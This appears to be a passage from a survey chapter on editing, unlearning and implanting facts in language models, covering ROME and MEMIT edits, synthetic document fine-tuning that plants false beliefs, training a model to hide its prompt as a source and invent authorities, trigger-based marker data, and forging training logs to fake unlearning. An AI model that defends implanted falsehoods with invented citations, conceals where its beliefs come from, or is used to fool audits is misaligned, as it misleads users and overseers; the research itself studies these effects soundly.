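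Missing facts can't explain these scores, because the ROME-edited model could state every fact in the chain separately in 84.6% of cases. But the scores before and after editing may not be comparable. The original model's training text could have stated that Carrie Johnson was the prime minister's wife, so the model didn't need to combine two facts. Most of the invented chains wouldn't have appeared in any training text. A sentence about Carrie Johnson is also a separate source for the old answer, and editing the prime minister's name doesn't remove it.

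The order in which a model processes information may also contribute to the difficulty. On Geva and colleagues' account, early layers gather information about a subject named in the prompt, and later layers extract the answer. If "Sunak" emerges only in the later layers, the model may be unable to retrieve his wife's name before it has to answer. Writing down the first answer would then help, because it makes "Sunak" part of the text the model reads. When Zhong and colleagues prompted the ROME-edited model to write out its reasoning, its score on the chained questions rose from 7.4% to 19.9%.

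In-context editing has a similar advantage. Cohen and colleagues put the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that", and this gave the best overall results in their tests. On the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, it beat ROME by an average of 29 points.

### Working out the consequences while answering

Newer models often write out their reasoning without being told to. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* that this makes the earlier results too pessimistic. They distinguish direct generalization, where an edit changes the answer to a complex question immediately, from compositional generalization, where the model combines the edited fact with others while it writes.

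Ye and colleagues see direct generalization as difficult in principle. An edit specifies how the model should complete one kind of prompt. Infinitely many models could satisfy it and still give different answers to every question that follows from the fact, so those answers must depend on something else, often an unexamined technical setting. For example, MEMIT usually optimises its new vector with a learning rate of 0.5, which makes the vector unlike any the model normally produces. Lowering the rate to 0.01 reduced unwanted side effects more than a method designed to prevent them did.

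Editing one fact about a subject can disrupt a model's answers on other facts about the same subject. When Ye and colleagues asked MEMIT-edited models about a different property of an edited subject, the models gave the newly inserted object a higher probability than the right answer 70% to 75% of the time. After the Curie edit, such a model might rank "krypton" above "Warsaw" as her place of birth. This is consistent with how these methods attach an edit to the subject's name.

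Ye and colleagues tested compositional generalization by giving edited chat models multi-step questions in the usual chat format, with no special instructions. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 on how well it agreed with the new fact.

| Model | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 55.0 | 52.0 | 17.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.0 | 64.6 | 57.6 | 16.6 |

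The newer Qwen3.5-9B had an average rating of 65.8 after ROME edits. 56.7% of its answers got the top rating and 24.2% got the lowest, so in most cases the model either used the new fact fully or didn't use it at all. Among its correct answers, 81.3% worked through the steps in order, compared with 75% before editing.

The results improve on those from 2023 and suggest that better reasoning can make up for some of the weaknesses of an old editing method. But the models, questions and scoring also changed, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference comes from reasoning. GPT-J could also write out its steps in Zhong and colleagues' test, and it still failed four times out of five.

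Compositional generalization also leaves the related facts in the weights unchanged. An edited model might reason from Merz to the Christian Democrats when it has room to write out its reasoning, but name the Social Democrats when a user asks for a one-word answer. Compositional generalization doesn't make the edited fact better supported either. A model that reasons well from the false claim about krypton would also conclude, falsely, that Marie Curie discovered a noble gas.

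### Facts that other facts imply

Unlearning a fact resembles AGM contraction, because the fact can still follow from others that remain. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an invented woman, Camila Flores, whose child is Wyatt Ross. A model might stop stating this fact but still state that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father. A user could then infer that Wyatt is Camila's child, although in real life he might be her stepson.

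Let *K* be the facts the model has stored, *U* the facts that unlearning removes, and *R* a set of rules for drawing conclusions. Wu and colleagues call a fact *k* deeply unlearned if

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\, R)$$

where Ω(*K* \ *U*, *R*) contains the remaining facts and everything that follows from them by the rules. They prefer to remove as little as possible, so they look for minimal sets *U*\*, from which no fact can be left out without making *k* deducible again. What remains after removing a minimal set is a remainder in AGM's sense. Wu and colleagues don't rank the remainders by entrenchment, so they count any minimal set as equally good.

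If these were the only three facts about the family, there would be two minimal sets, each containing the target fact and one of the two facts about Xavier. Wu and colleagues measure recall, the largest share of any minimal set that a method removed. A method that removed only the target would have a recall of one half. They also measure accuracy, the share of facts outside that minimal set that the model still gives.

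Their artificial dataset has 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 people, with 48 rules such as "a husband's child is also the wife's child". They fine-tuned four language models on it and tried to make the models unlearn 55 relationships, one at a time, with four methods including gradient ascent and NPO.

Gradient ascent could remove just the target fact with little other damage, but no method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy. On Llama 2, gradient ascent had an average recall of 0.75 while accuracy stayed above 0.8. When recall was above 0.8, accuracy fell to 0.77. Even an accuracy of 0.8 is poor, since it means losing about 140 of the 700 facts to remove one. A recall of 0.8 also doesn't meet the definition, because a single remaining chain of facts is enough to deduce the target.

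### Real facts and uncertain clues

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, tested facts that models had learned in ordinary training. For each of two models, they chose 200 facts from YAGO3-10, a database built largely from Wikipedia and Wikidata. After unlearning, they asked the model about related facts and kept those it affirmed with enough confidence. Another language model then rated, from 0 to 5, how easily it could infer the unlearned fact from these related facts alone. A drop from 5 before unlearning to 1 afterwards would give an unlearning effectiveness of (5 − 1)/5 = 0.8.

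In most cases, unlearning effectiveness was at least 20% lower when the judge could use related facts than when it considered only the target fact. The table shows three of the tests. NegGrad+ is gradient ascent with a retain loss.

| Model and method | Effectiveness, target alone | Effectiveness, with related facts | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, NPO on sentences | 0.181 | 0.010 | 98.9% |
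| Qwen2.5, NPO on sentences | 0.389 | 0.244 | 94.3% |
| Llama 3, NegGrad+ on questions | 0.956 | 0.904 | 17.5% |

NegGrad+ did very well with Llama 3 only because it also changed most of the model's answers about nearby facts. When a method didn't change those answers, the model usually kept the facts that supported the target too.

Some of these inferences are weaker than Wu and colleagues' deductions. In one case, a model had apparently forgotten that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto, but it still affirmed that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the forgotten fact from these two facts, but they only make it more likely, since an owner can hire many architects. Wei and colleagues found that the judge's scores on 50 targets correlated strongly with those of three PhD students. This shows that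 people find the same clues suggestive, which matters for privacy because a good guess can also be harmful.

### Choosing which supporting facts to remove

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, try to remove a target fact together with as few supporting facts as possible. Their method first searches for chains of facts that connect the target's subject to its object. It uses both the model's answers and names decoded from the model's internal vectors, because the answers alone miss some chains. After discarding chains that don't support the target, it chooses a minimum cut, the set of facts with the lowest total confidence that breaks every remaining chain.

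Suppose the target is the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley, from the Harry Potter novels, are siblings. The model has stored that Arthur is Ron's father with a confidence of 0.9 and Ginny's father with 0.6. It has stored that Molly is Ron's mother with 0.8 and Ginny's mother with 0.7. Each parent provides one chain for deducing the target, so the method has to remove one fact about each parent. The best choice is to remove both facts about Ginny, because they have the lowest total confidence, 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3. The two facts about Ron total 1.7.

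Wang and colleagues report that this gives much deeper forgetting than removing the target alone, and does less damage than removing every supporting fact. They tested it on facts from the novels with Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. The search averaged 80.2 seconds per target. A truth maintenance system would have recorded the supporting facts, but this program has to reconstruct them by querying the model, and it may miss some.

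This method uses confidence where AGM uses entrenchment, but confidence is a poor substitute. Entrenchment reflects how useful a belief is, whereas a model can assign very high confidence to a false statement. Holmov and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL gave facts inserted with ROME far higher probabilities than it had given the originals. If this method's confidence scores behave the same way, the method would tend to keep a planted falsehood and remove a true fact.

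Whether a developer should remove supporting facts depends on the request. If a publisher wants the influence of one document about Camila and Wyatt removed, the facts about Xavier can stay, as long as other documents state them. If Camila wants her relationship to Wyatt kept private, the developer will also have to make the model forget a true fact about her husband or her child, even though nobody objected to its source.

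## Whether a model defends an implanted fact and gives reasons for it

An edit with ROME or MEMIT changes one answer and mostly leaves related facts unchanged. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) also supplies the related facts. A researcher describes a world in which some claim is true, has a language model turn the description into thousands of documents, and trains the target model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested what they call belief depth, the extent to which facts implanted this way behave like facts learned in ordinary training.

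A deeply implanted fact should affect tasks that involve it only indirectly, and the model should keep to it when challenged. The model's internal vectors for the claim should also resemble those for true statements. Researchers can test all three properties without deciding whether a language model believes things as people do.

### Forty thousand documents about cake

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and grouped them by plausibility. One of these facts is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is about 350°F.

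| Class | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Cakes should bake at 450°F |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | Assad's government crushed the uprising of December 2024 |

Each fact came with several paragraphs of background, which removes some of the ambiguity that Hase and colleagues found in short edits. For example, if the fact were that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the background could specify whether the Earth's year would still have the same length.

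The researchers compared three ways of implanting the facts. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation), and they used the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, which changes an MLP matrix while preserving its outputs for other keys, they split each description into single-sentence claims and inserted each claim as an edit. For SDF, they generated 40,000 documents per fact, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, at a cost of about $80. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a short tag at the start of each synthetic document. Without these measures, the model tended to bring up the implanted fact in unrelated conversations.

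The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because its format suits a short subject and object. A claim like "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" doesn't identify the amendment, but adding that context makes the vector that the edit depends on less distinct. AlphaEdit's poor results therefore show that it is bad at implanting a detailed story, which is a different task from changing one triple.

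### Using the fact in other tasks

To test the cake fact indirectly, Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate bakeries' maintenance budgets. Another language model judged whether each answer agreed with the false or the true version. Prompting and SDF worked well on most facts, though less well on egregious ones in the practical tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed. Models trained only on English documents also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

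The scores leave out answers the judge found ambiguous, which can make a fact look more firmly implanted than it is. If 40 of 100 answers agreed with the false version, 10 agreed with the true one and 50 were ambiguous, the score would be 80%. Events after the knowledge cutoff provide the weakest evidence, because the original model already found many of the false versions plausible. The original model also declined to answer about half of the direct questions on these events, while the fine-tuned model declined 20%.

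*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports a weaker effect. Its synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed a model's sentiment on direct questions, but not its behavior on practical tasks or loosely related questions. Those topics involve attitudes as well as facts, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

The variety of the documents may also matter. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. With the least variety, every document paraphrased the same description. More variety made little difference to performance on direct questions but greatly improved it on indirect ones. A model that repeats a fact fluently may therefore have learned little about how to use it.

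### Arguing for a false fact

One test used a system prompt saying that the models had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. The SDF model answered that, "according to verified information", the 2022 Kansas abortion amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. The prompted model correctly answered that voters had rejected it. Across the 24 facts, the warning reduced agreement with the false version only slightly for SDF but substantially for prompting.

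Slocum and colleagues also had a second language model argue against each fact over four turns. When challenged on the narrow margin in Kansas, the SDF model attributed it to high rural turnout, which had offset opposition in suburban areas such as Camden County. Kansas has no Camden County; the name came from the false description that the training documents were based on. The prompted model eventually apologised and called its account problematic, but never fully withdrew the claim.

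A model might give such answers because training taught it to play along. To check this, the researchers told an unmodified model to pretend that each false fact was true, then put it in situations where a wrong answer would cause harm. For subtle facts and events before the cutoff, it gave the false answer much less often than the SDF models did. This is fairly good evidence that the SDF models weren't simply playing along.

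Longer reasoning did not consistently reduce agreement with the false facts either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and tried four ways of making it think longer. They asked for up to 30 steps, asked for more rigorous analysis, told the model to think for anywhere from five seconds to a working day, and forced it to use a fixed number of tokens. In one answer about baking a cake, the model noted that 350°F was common advice and still chose the implanted 450°F.

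The model switched between the false and true versions of a fact during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. It usually switched from false to true for egregious facts and from true to false for more plausible ones. The tests stopped at 1,200 tokens because the model began repeating itself. Current reasoning models are much stronger than Qwen3-32B and might do better, though in this study the false facts were at least as firmly implanted in larger models as in smaller ones.

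Outside evidence was better than argument at correcting SDF models. When a simulated web search returned the true account, they gave the false answer much less often. But a search result with the false account had a similarly strong effect on the original model, even though it had learned the truth in training. Both models responded to authoritative text, whether or not it was right. A user can therefore often correct a false answer within a conversation by supplying a reliable source, but a convincing fake source can also lead a model to give a false answer.

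### Where the reasons come from

Another implanted fact is that traders unconsciously favor prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. When asked whether a finance degree should include neuroscience, the SDF model recommended including it and cited research by Dr. Elena Marconi, brain scans by Dr. James Chen at Stanford, and an analysis of 14 million trades by the Oxford Financial Mathematics Institute. All of this evidence came from the false description. The model had learned the evidence the same way it learned the claim, so the user had no independent reason to believe the claim.

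The prompted model gave nearly the same answer with the same citations. Anyone who could read its system prompt would see where the answer and citations came from, but a user of the SDF model would need the training documents to find out. Those documents are both entailing, because they state the fact, and influential, because they caused the model to learn it. A tracing tool that could search them might find perfect matches but no good evidence that the fact is true. The documents also all derive from one description, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond that description.

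The citations can point to real works. In a variant of SDF with synthetic conversations instead of documents, one training conversation recommended Wayne Gisslen's textbook *Professional Baking* as an authority on the 450°F standard. A model trained on such text could attribute a false claim to a real book, and the user would have to open the book to find the mistake.

Confident language is also an unreliable sign that a model's answer is correct. Given the same warning about false fine-tuning, the AlphaEdit model cited "my training data" for the correct result in Kansas, while the SDF model cited "verified information" for the wrong one. High token probabilities can mislead too, since false facts inserted with ROME also have them.

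Training can also make a model worse at naming a source in its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, wanted a model that would accept any fact placed in a special field of its system prompt. Researchers could use such a model in safety tests, for example by telling it that it isn't being tested. The original model, Qwen3-8B, almost always correctly named the prompt as the source when it used a false fact from it, and they wanted to remove this behavior.

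Researchers trained the model on documents about many false facts, with a special field stating the fact before each document. An answer counted as a success only if it used the fact without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions about facts that weren't in the training data, the success rate rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. In example answers, the trained model presented the false fact as its own knowledge, invented authorities to support it, and dismissed the true account as outdated.

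Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to penalise any mention of the prompt as a source, including in the model's reasoning. They warn that this may have taught the model to stop mentioning the prompt without making the fact more deeply held. Their models also abandoned the fact under repeated challenges more often than models trained with SDF on a single fact. Still, the experiments show that a model can be trained to stop giving a correct source while that source remains in its prompt.

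### What internal tests can distinguish

To compare implanted facts with true statements inside the model, Slocum and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that calculates

$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma(w\cdot h + b)$$

where *h* is the model's vector at the last token of a statement, *w* and *b* are numbers learned from examples, and σ converts the result to a probability. The examples were 200 true and false statements about how to categorise people, companies and other things. The cake fact passes if the probe classifies the statement with 450°F as true and the one with 350°F as false.

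Prompting and SDF both did well on this test, except with the most egregious facts. But the prompted models often abandoned the same facts when challenged, so a model can evidently pass the test without holding a fact firmly.

In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements. They used SDF to implant 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, and also included 20 topics that they hadn't implanted. They trained probes on 59 of the 60 topics and tested them on the one left out. Because some of the implanted facts were true, a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising synthetic training data.

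These probes identified most of the SDF falsehoods, but missed all the events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five before it. Internal tests like these are therefore least useful for the falsehoods most likely to fool people. Far more users would believe a false report of a committee vote than a claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

A detectable difference doesn't prove that the model treats a claim as false. When the researchers broke one probe down into more interpretable features, some responded to false statements, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to whether something was normal or surprising. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web text, so the probe may have partly detected their style.

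The models' behavior also suggests that egregious facts are less firmly implanted. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find errors in a text. When models saw the full true and false accounts side by side, neither prompting nor SDF reliably made them choose the false account of an egregious fact.

The probability the original model gave to a false answer in a multiple-choice question predicted how well SDF would implant that answer, with an *r*² near 0.6 on most measures. A model's existing knowledge therefore gives some protection against falsehoods that contradict it, but little against plausible ones.

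SDF can also weaken this protection. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether names, including Hogwarts and the "Ondari River", which they had made up, were real or fictional. Models trained with ordinary SDF on one fact became worse at telling real names from fictional ones. The model trained to accept facts from its prompt kept most of this ability.

### Repetition and credibility

Implanting a fact usually took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens, and egregious facts benefited from more. For plausible facts, Slocum and colleagues could use far fewer documents if they trained the model on them repeatedly. This worked less well for a false claim about a common software practice, where agreement fell from 80% to 50% when they replaced 40,000 different documents with 2,000 repeated ones.

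How credible the documents looked mattered much less. The researchers rewrote them to cite well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or nobody at all, and found no difference in how well the documents implanted the facts. Replacing technical language with everyday language made the documents less effective for some facts, but also more generic. Earlier work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) had suggested that models learn more from sources that look trustworthy. That effect may depend on a model having seen which sources turn out to be reliable, and these documents gave it little chance to learn this.

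The researchers added a warning to every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version pointed out which claims were false. Both warnings weakened the implantation of egregious facts but had little or no effect on the others, although the models readily recognised the documents as false when asked about them. The only measure that fully prevented implantation was training on conversations in which a system prompt told the model to pretend the facts were true.

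These results weaken the case for recording provenance by writing it into the training text. A developer could train a model on documents that cite the parliamentary record of Merz's election, but the results give little reason to think that the model would hold the fact more firmly than if the documents had cited no source.

### Whether a model can report an implanted fact

If a model could identify which of its facts someone had implanted, users would have at least part of a record of changes. Slocum and colleagues told SDF models that they had recently been fine-tuned on false information and asked what that information was. Models trained without the added web pages and tags sometimes identified the right subject. For example, one model trained on a false account of the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug in its answer.

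However, the models named the implanted fact about as often when the question said that the new information was true. Training had made the subject unusually prominent, so it came up whenever someone asked about recent changes. With the web pages and tags included, the models almost never identified the fact in a single answer. Models first trained on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about SDF accepted the implanted facts just as readily as models without that training.

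Longer questioning was more successful. A second language model, which didn't know the fact, could often help the first one identify it over four turns. Asking about "surprising beliefs" also worked well, probably because the training documents described so many of their claims as surprising, which a more careful writer could avoid.

Asking a model directly whether someone has changed it is less informative. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), which tests whether models detect changes to their own earlier answers, cites evidence that models tend to answer yes when asked whether they detected tampering. A "yes" would be weak evidence of an edit unless unedited models usually answered no to the same question.

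An investigator who has the original model can compare its internal vectors with those of the fine-tuned one. Slocum and colleagues did this for SDF models trained without the web pages and tags. They ran the comparison on ordinary web text unrelated to the implanted facts, and the differences still pointed to words about those facts. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports similar traces for several of the same facts, including the one about cake. An investigator can learn from such traces what the training was about, even when the model doesn't mention it, but not whether the claim is true.

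## Proving that training data has been removed

If the developer tells the newspaper that its article on Merz's election no longer affects the model, the newspaper or a regulator acting for it may want proof. A verifier could examine the model's outputs, its weights, or the process that produced the weights.

A verifier can't tell from the model's outputs whether the article was removed, because the model also learned from thousands of other articles that Merz is chancellor. The weights are hard to judge without knowing what they would have been if the article had never been in the training set. The remaining option is to check the training process. A developer who retrained the model could hand over a log of the run and let the verifier confirm that the article isn't in it, but a dishonest developer can sometimes rewrite such a log without changing the model.

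### Rewriting a training log

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, start from a training log called a proof of learning. The developer saves checkpoints (copies of the weights), the data used between them, and the settings. A verifier picks a step, loads the checkpoint before it, repeats the step on the logged data, and measures how far the result is from the next checkpoint. Small differences are acceptable because different hardware rounds numbers differently. A "proof of unlearning" would be such a log in which the disputed document never appears.

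The weakness is that each step uses the average gradient of a minibatch, a small group of training examples:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\nabla L(w_t, x_i)$$

Here *w* stands for the weights, *b* is the number of examples and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. In a simple example, a model has a single weight of 5 and the learning rate is 0.1. The minibatch contains one harmless document with a gradient of 1 and the disputed article with a gradient of 3. Their average is 2, so the weight moves to 4.8. Two other documents, each with a gradient of 2, would also move the weight to 4.8. The developer can log those two documents instead, and a verifier who repeats the step will get the logged result.

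Proofs of learning were designed to establish who trained a model. A thief who steals only the finished weights would have to invent a whole plausible training run, which is hard because small errors build up over many steps. A developer who wants to avoid unlearning, however, already has a genuine training log and only needs to alter the steps that used the disputed document.

Thudi and colleagues call this forging. Let *g*(*w*, *x*) be the weights after a training step on minibatch *x*. A dataset *D′* forges a dataset *D* with error ε if, for every log of training on *D*, someone could replace each minibatch with one from *D′*, written *x̃*, and keep all the checkpoints, so that

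$$d\big(w_{i+1},\; g(w_i, \tilde{x}_i)\big) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every step } i$$

where *d* measures the distance between two sets of weights. The datasets are forgeable if this works in both directions. When ε is zero, two datasets are forgeable exactly when training on either can produce the same sequences of checkpoints.

They also prove that forging gets easier as minibatches grow. If the updates from single examples have variance σ², summed over all the weights, then the average over *b* examples has variance σ²/*b*. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that this average lies more than ε from its mean is at most σ²/(*b*ε²). With σ² = 1, *b* = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, that chance is at most 10%. Two independent minibatches will therefore both be within 0.1 of the mean, and so within 0.2 of each other, at least 81% of the time. As *b* grows without limit, the probability of a match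 approaches 1 for any fixed tolerance. But if ε is one millionth, the bound on the chance of a larger deviation doesn't fall below 100% until a minibatch has more than a trillion examples.

In practice, searching for a good match works much better than the inequality suggests. Thudi and colleagues trained LeNet5, a small image classifier, on pictures of handwritten digits, then tried to remove one picture from the log. They drew many random minibatches from the remaining pictures and kept the one whose step came closest to the original. With minibatches of 1,000, the error was about 10⁻⁶. When they drew only from a fixed set of 1,000 pictures, a sixtieth of the data, the error was still below 10⁻⁴. They left language models to future work.

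Thudi and colleagues conclude that neither a model's weights nor a sequence of checkpoints can prove unlearning, and that an auditor can check only whether the developer ran a particular procedure. This is compatible with the definition of unlearning that Yoon and colleagues defend, which compares the distributions of models that two procedures produce. An auditor can't tell which distribution a single finished model came from, just as one roll of a die can't show whether the die is fair. Thudi and colleagues' stronger claim, that approximate unlearning is ill-defined, applies mainly to definitions that ask only whether the final weights could have come from the remaining data. Under those definitions, a developer who can forge the log counts as having unlearned the article without changing the model.

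The argument also affects source tracing. If two different minibatches account for the same training step equally well, no one can tell from the checkpoints alone which documents the model learned a fact from. Anyone using an influence score has to assume that the training data was reported honestly.

### How rare the substitutes are

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) reply in *The Measure of Deception* that usable substitutes are extremely rare. They calculate how much of the space of possible data consists of points whose gradient is within ε of the gradient of the point to be removed.

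Linear regression shows why the set is small. The model predicts *y* from a vector *x* using weights *w*, and the gradient of its squared error is (*xᵀw* − *y*)*x*. A substitute (*z*, *t*) matches exactly only if

$$(z^Tw - t)\,z = (x^Tw - y)\,x$$

This means *z* must be a multiple of *x*. For example, if *w* = (1, 1), *x* = (1, 0) and *y* = 0, the gradient is (1, 0). The point *z* = (2, 0) with *t* = 1.5 has an error of 0.5, so its gradient is 0.5 × (2, 0), which is also (1, 0). The exact matches form a curve, which has no volume in the space of all data points. If the model also has a constant term, the original point is the only exact match.

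For smooth models in general, Dixit and colleagues show that the volume of approximate matches shrinks at least as fast as

$$\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2}$$

where *d* is the number of dimensions of the data and *r* is the number of directions in which changing the data hardly changes the gradient. With *d* − *r* = 20, reducing the tolerance to a tenth of its value reduces this bound by a factor of ten billion. They also show that a random draw from a reasonably smooth distribution will almost never land in the set. A forger would therefore need highly unusual data, which a statistical test on the logged minibatches might expose.

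However, rare points can still be easy to find. Finding the substitute in the regression example took one line of algebra, and Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that a forger can construct such points by solving the equations. Their bound also contains a constant that grows with the dimension of the data, so for a fixed tolerance it becomes uninformative once the dimension is high enough. And it covers only a single forged step, while a forger might allow a small deviation in one step and correct it in a later one.

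Minibatch size is the most important limit for language models. Replacing one example among *B* changes the average gradient by only 1/*B* of the difference between the two examples' gradients. If their gradients differ by 2, the average changes by 1 in a minibatch of two and by about 0.001 in a minibatch of 2,048, one of the sizes in Chang, Park and colleagues' experiments on OLMo. Dixit and colleagues' bound grows with *B*, and as *B* approaches infinity, any replacement works.

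The bound also assumes that data points vary continuously, but newspapers often print the same agency report almost word for word. If the retain set contains a near copy of the disputed article, a forger can substitute the copy for the article in the training log without it looking unusual. The forgery then hides relatively little, because a properly retrained model would also have learned from the copy.

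### Whether a verifier would notice

Whether a forged step passes depends on how much error the verifier has to tolerate. Repeating an honest step rarely gives exactly the same numbers, because computers round after each addition and graphics chips may add the same numbers in a different order each time. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured this error on four small models, including a transformer with about 658,000 weights. With ordinary 32-bit numbers on the same hardware, it never exceeded about 10⁻⁶.

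Forging a whole minibatch produced errors at least 10,000 times larger than the honest ones in the 32-bit and float16 formats, so a well-informed verifier would catch the forgery. In bfloat16, which is less precise, the forged errors were still about 100 times larger.

Replacing one example in a minibatch of 100 was harder to detect. In bfloat16, the error was sometimes no larger than the noise from an honest computation and sometimes about ten times larger. Its size depended mostly on how well the model already predicted the example. A well-predicted example has a small gradient, so replacing it with another small-gradient example adds little error. Early in training, when gradients are large, Suliman and colleagues often found no good substitute. A forger has to replace the example every time it appears, so one bad match could expose the forgery if the verifier checks that step.

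A verifier may also reject an honest developer's log. In one setup, a verifier using an RTX 4090 graphics chip would see errors of about 10⁻⁸ and might set the limit there, but an honest log from a Tesla V100 could differ by 10⁻⁶ and be rejected. Raising the limit to 10⁻⁶ would allow the honest log, but Thudi and colleagues achieved errors of about that size by forging, although in a different setup. Baluta and colleagues, whose work Suliman and colleagues discuss, would accept no error. An exact match is achievable with the original hardware, software and random seeds, but few outside verifiers will have all three.

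These results suggest that forgery is difficult in most cases, because real documents are unlikely to match closely enough and constructed ones may look strange. Suliman and colleagues suspect that finding an exact match made of valid data may be computationally infeasible even for simple models. The exception to this difficulty is a single well-predicted document in a large minibatch at low precision. A newspaper article repeating a widely reported fact could easily fit that description late in training.

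### Checks on the finished model

Most outsiders will never see a training log and can only test the model, usually with membership inference, which estimates whether a given text was in the training data. If the test finds no sign of the text, it can't distinguish the model from one that was never trained on the text, but a different test might.

Test results can wrongly suggest that data remains in a model or that it has been removed. In Lu, Pan and colleagues' experiment with scientific abstracts, even the models retrained without the disputed texts scored above chance. An auditor who treated any score above chance as a failure would have rejected them. Setting a fairer limit requires a retrained model, or something close to one, for comparison.

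A developer can also adjust the unlearning to pass the test. In Niu, Ma and colleagues' experiments on BBC news articles, NPO moved a related measure of privacy leakage from far below its target range to far above it, so the measure presumably passed through the range. A developer who stopped there would get a good score by lowering the probabilities just enough, without necessarily removing what the model had learned.

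Planted marker data gives a clearer signal. Before handing over its documents, the owner adds examples that teach the model an unusual response to a secret trigger. After the unlearning request, the owner tries the trigger. Suppose the response appears 90% of the time if the model still has the marker and 10% of the time by chance if it doesn't. If the owner makes ten independent attempts and concludes that the marker remains when five or more produce the response, the owner will wrongly accuse an honest developer about 0.16% of the time and miss a remaining marker about 0.015% of the time.

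Random error is therefore a minor problem. A larger one is that a developer who recognises the marker could pass the test by training the model to ignore the trigger, even if the model kept everything else from the documents. The marker also has to be in place before training, as a watermark does.

*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024) tested two ways of cheating against two checks, marker data and log replay. A developer who forged the log and kept the old model rarely passed the marker test, because the trigger still worked. A developer who retrained deceptively passed it almost every time, as an honest one would, and also passed the replay with zero error, because the log described a real training run.

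A developer can retrain a model deceptively by choosing the minibatches. *zkUnlearner* (2025) explains that the disputed data's effect persists in the new model if each minibatch without the data produces nearly the same update as an original minibatch with it. The developer never trains the new model on the disputed data, but has to consult it to choose the substitute minibatches. Ordinary retraining would select minibatches without regard to that data.

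A model retrained without the data is the standard for unlearning, but comparing against one is practical mainly in small experiments, because a developer who had already retrained a large model could simply use it. The comparison also needs a suitable measure. *Machine Unlearning* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists the distance between the two models' weights as one common choice, but forging can make that distance small and chance can make it large.

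An example by Dixit and colleagues shows how large the effect of chance can be. They trained a one-weight model for 20 steps, starting nearly midway between two equally good solutions. With the original data, the weight approached −2. When they changed the first data point from −0.5 to 0.2, it approached 2 instead. Two honest runs could differ as much if they used the same data in a different order. A verifier could then learn very little about the removed document from the distance between weights.

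Comparing answers avoids this problem, but the tests on TOFU showed that in-context editing can pass such a comparison while leaving every old fact in the weights. Low attribution scores are also indirect evidence of removal.

### Proofs that a procedure was run

If auditors can check only the procedure, the developer needs a way to prove that it took place. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to show that a computation was carried out correctly without revealing the private data it used. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the contents of the training data and weights without disclosing them. The developer then runs the computation and produces a proof that the result follows from the committed inputs. Checking the proof takes far less work than repeating the computation.

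For removal, the developer would have to prove that training started from random weights, used only the committed data, and ended with the model now in service. If training started from an older checkpoint already trained on the article, leaving the article out of the later data would not prove removal. The committed data must also exclude copies of the article, and a simple file comparison would miss a copy with one changed comma.

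Even a perfect proof of computation doesn't stop a developer from training on substitutes chosen to imitate the deleted article. Thudi and colleagues make this point and suggest restricting where training data may come from. Another defence would be to select the documents in each minibatch using a random seed that the developer can't choose. *zkUnlearner* treats forging as a game that a dishonest developer tries to win, and proposes defences against searching randomly for substitutes and against using the most similar remaining example.

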